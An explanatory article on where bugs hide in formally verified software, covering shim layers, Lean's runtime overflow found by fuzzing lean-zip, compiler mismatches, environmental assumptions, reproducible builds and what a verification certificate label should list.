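Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. All three systems keep copies of data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that do this, which the proofs covered. Two of the bugs were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in the shim layer, their term for the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

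Verdi's shim layer, for instance, was written as if one call to the system function `recv` would return a client's whole request. The network may deliver a request in pieces, so the server sometimes tried to process an incomplete request and crashed. In another case, a client could inject a second command into a request by putting a line break in the name of the item it asked for.

A recent test of AI-written code had a similar result. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented it with the words "Not tested. Proved." One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the program with 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. Nearly 106 million runs produced no memory error in the verified code.

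The agent found the overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, that sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size field could trigger this overflow. The agent also found that the code for reading ZIP archives, which had no theorems, crashes when a file's stated size is several exabytes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix to the runtime.

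Ordinary testing can find faults in libraries because they show up as crashes and wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the places where verified code meets unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Consumers should test the same places, such as file parsers, network code and wrappers.

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, agrees about where the bugs are. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* says they recur in interface code and wrappers, while large verified components have remained free of them. Kobeissi's audit of two Cryspen libraries contradicts the claim about verified components. Of the 13 vulnerabilities he presents, nine were in unverified code and four were in verified specifications and proofs. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Symbolic Software, reports 16 vulnerabilities across six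 projects. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company, so the two counts don't come from independent critics.

### The compiler

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has some unverified parts. In work from 2011 that kirancodes cites, researchers tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

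Most compilers have no such proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, concerns a Lean function that extracts part of a string. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition that Lean uses in proofs gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Because Lean can also run compiled code to settle a step in a proof, Trail of Bits was able to prove both answers and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The axiom list contained an extra name with `_native` in it, so a consumer who permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

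However, checking the axiom list doesn't ensure that the compiled program behaves as proved. A developer could prove that a function never reveals more than one byte of a secret string, without running any compiled code in the proof. The list would show no suspicious axioms, but the executable could still print the whole secret if the compiled function differs from its definition. To find such mismatches, the consumer can run the compiled functions on many inputs, including extreme ones, and compare the outputs with what the checker computes from the definitions.

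### The operating system, network and processor

Proofs about running programs also make assumptions about the environment the programs run in. One of Chapar's algorithms assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that may lose or duplicate messages. A lost message could prevent clients from ever seeing an update, and a duplicate could bring back an old value. Kobeissi's audit included a similar failure, in which versions of the code for different processors stored the bytes of a number in different orders, causing decryption failures in Signal.

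Failures caused by a false assumption may appear only under load or on another machine. The consumer should therefore write down each assumption and violate it in a test, for example by dropping messages, filling the disk or killing the program halfway through a write. For a formal model of a processor, like those behind the 2026 library and Signal proofs, testers can run the same random instructions on the model and on a real chip and compare the results.

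### From the checked code to the installed program

A company can install a different program from the one the checker examined without any visible sign. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a critical commentary on Kobeissi's findings, says that only 58.4% of the deployed code for ML-KEM, an encryption standard, had its proofs checked. A user of such a library can't tell from the word "verified" whether their processor will run the checked or the unchecked code.

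To ensure that the installed program is the one the proof covers, the release build should run the checker on every source file it is about to compile, and stop if a proof fails or is missing. Somebody should then rebuild the program from the checked source on a clean machine and compare its hash with that of the released program. A hash is a short number computed from all the bytes of a file, and in practice two different files never have the same one. The hashes will match only if the build is reproducible, so the compiler must not insert the current time, for instance. If the proof is about machine code, the consumer only needs to compare the hash of the file the checker read with the hash of the installed file.

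### Bugs in what was proved and in what was assumed

| Software | Bugs reported | In specifications or proofs | In tools, runtime or unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cryspen's two libraries | 13 | 4 | 9 |

The table has no column for code that violated a correctly proved specification, because these studies report no such bug. This is partly a matter of definition, since a bug that the specification allows counts as a fault in the specification. Kobeissi reports a proof of a false statement about converting data to bytes, but this is not an exception, because a sound checker accepts a false statement only if some assumption is false.

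Still, the proofs did remove real bugs. Fonseca and colleagues examined known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs and found many in the protocols, where the verified systems had none. The bug counts are small, and people looked harder in some places than in others, so they don't show how many bugs a typical verified program has, but they do suggest where to look first.

### Safe parts that fail together

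Two pieces of code can each be safe under their own assumptions and fail when a developer combines them. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Whose fault is it anyway?*, studied this in C projects where AI assistants had rewritten some of the functions. One such function copies data from an address that its caller supplies. The existing program calls the function in a loop, and after the first pass it sets the address to NULL, which means "no address". The second pass then crashes. An analysis of the function alone gives this result:

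> If the address is NULL, the function fails. If it isn't, the function is safe.

Bug-finding tools often don't report conditional faults like this, because many callers never trigger them. Lin and colleagues' tool, SILC, records the condition and looks for a caller that violates it. It then determines which side is responsible and adds a wrapper, which in this case returns an error if the address is NULL. Lin and colleagues evaluated SILC on 1,020 generated functions for 19 open-source projects. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can avoid them reliably if it is given only half of the program.

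A verifier can handle such conditions as preconditions, but some conflicts don't appear in any precondition. Suppose two plug-ins each come with a proof that they use at most 60 megabytes, and the server has 100. Both claims are true, but the server can still run out of memory. Or suppose one plug-in is allowed to read customer data but not use the network, and the other is allowed to use the network but not read customer data. If they share a folder for temporary files, the data can still leak through it. The consumer therefore needs a claim about the whole system, with a proof that it follows from the claims about the parts.

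### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to specific code, running with specific dependencies on a specific kind of machine. If any of these changes, someone has to check again.

Renewing the certificate after a code change can be routine. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip. The project accepted a change only if the proof still worked or the agents repaired it. In one benchmark, the optimised version compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77.

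Updating a dependency can change which axioms a proof relies on. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* rechecked 26 Lean files behind results on its own website. Six kernels accepted all of them, but the newest Lean release could no longer compile two, and it changed the list of axioms for eight theorems. For example, a one-line theorem about even numbers used two standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because the proof of a supporting fact in Lean's library had changed. The extra axiom was harmless, but a consumer whose policy permitted only the first two would have had to reject an unchanged file.

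Running the same source on a new platform can invalidate an assumption. If the upload service relied on Go's `os.Root` and the company moved it to Node.js, that type could no longer prevent the swapped-link attack. The contract of `WriteReport` would then fail to hold, but Dafny would still accept the code.

Finding a bug in the checker also puts old certificates in doubt. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs on the repaired kernel, which they can do only if they have kept the proofs. Rechecking may be difficult for very large projects. De Moura says the current method of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

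### Whether "formally verified" is a useful description

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He is optimistic about formal verification, but he argues that a bug report is much easier to check, because anyone can run the input it gives. A verification claim covers every possible run, so one mistake in a definition, a machine model or the prover may invalidate it, and all of these are hard to review.

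Keles also thinks the old safeguards no longer work. Other researchers spent years reviewing and building on CompCert and the seL4 kernel, both described as verified, and both still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, far more than experts can review. Even for proofs about machine code, he considers the trusted base "still huge", because it includes the rules of the processor and of Linux processes.

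In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, De Moura says that Lean is a big program, but that trusting a result requires trusting only the kernel. This holds even if the AI system that found the proof, or the software that helped it, is error-prone or malicious. A sceptic can also export the proof as data and check it with another kernel. Trust then rests on a program small enough for people to attack, repair and eventually verify, and each repair protects every later check.

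These positions conflict less than they seem to, because de Moura addresses whether the theorem has a valid proof, while Keles mainly worries about whether the theorem describes the product. The bug counts support both, since the studies found no failures in correctly proved code and many in the code around it. Keles approves of comparator, and de Moura warns that compiler and runtime bugs could affect even a verified kernel.

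Keles has the better argument about wording. "Not tested. Proved." was a fair description of lean-zip's compression functions, but a reader could easily think it also covered the archive parser. Keles asks for a list of what has been proved, what is trusted and what is left out.

### A label for the certificate

Comparator's configuration file, which Reservoir reproduces, already lists the theorems to check and the axioms to permit. A useful label includes these along with the assumptions, the tools and the identity of the installed program. The table shows such a label for the upload function, assuming the company compiles the Dafny code to Go and implements `WriteReport` with `os.Root`. The company should fill in the label from its own run of the tools, because a label copied from the model would be another claim without evidence.

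| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Program | Upload service for Linux on x86-64, with the full SHA-256 hash of the installed file |
| Proved | For every name and all data, `Save` calls `WriteReport` only with a name that is not empty, "." or ".." and contains no slash |
| Claim that follows from the proof and the assumptions | Every file that `Save` opens lies in the folder that was at /srv/reports when the program started |
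| Assumptions about the code | `WriteReport` opens files only through `os.Root`; `Save` has no other way to open files |
| Assumptions about the machine | No hard links or bind mounts lead out of the folder; Linux and the processor behave as documented |
| Statements accepted without proof | One, the contract of `WriteReport` |
| Tools trusted | Dafny, its solver, and the Go compiler and runtime, each with its exact version |
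| Evidence for the assumptions | Name of the person who reviewed `WriteReport`; results of attacks with links and swapped links on the installed program |
| Not covered | Overwriting an earlier report, the contents of files, the preview library |
| Check again when | The hash changes; the company updates Linux or moves the service; somebody reports a soundness bug in Dafny or its solver |
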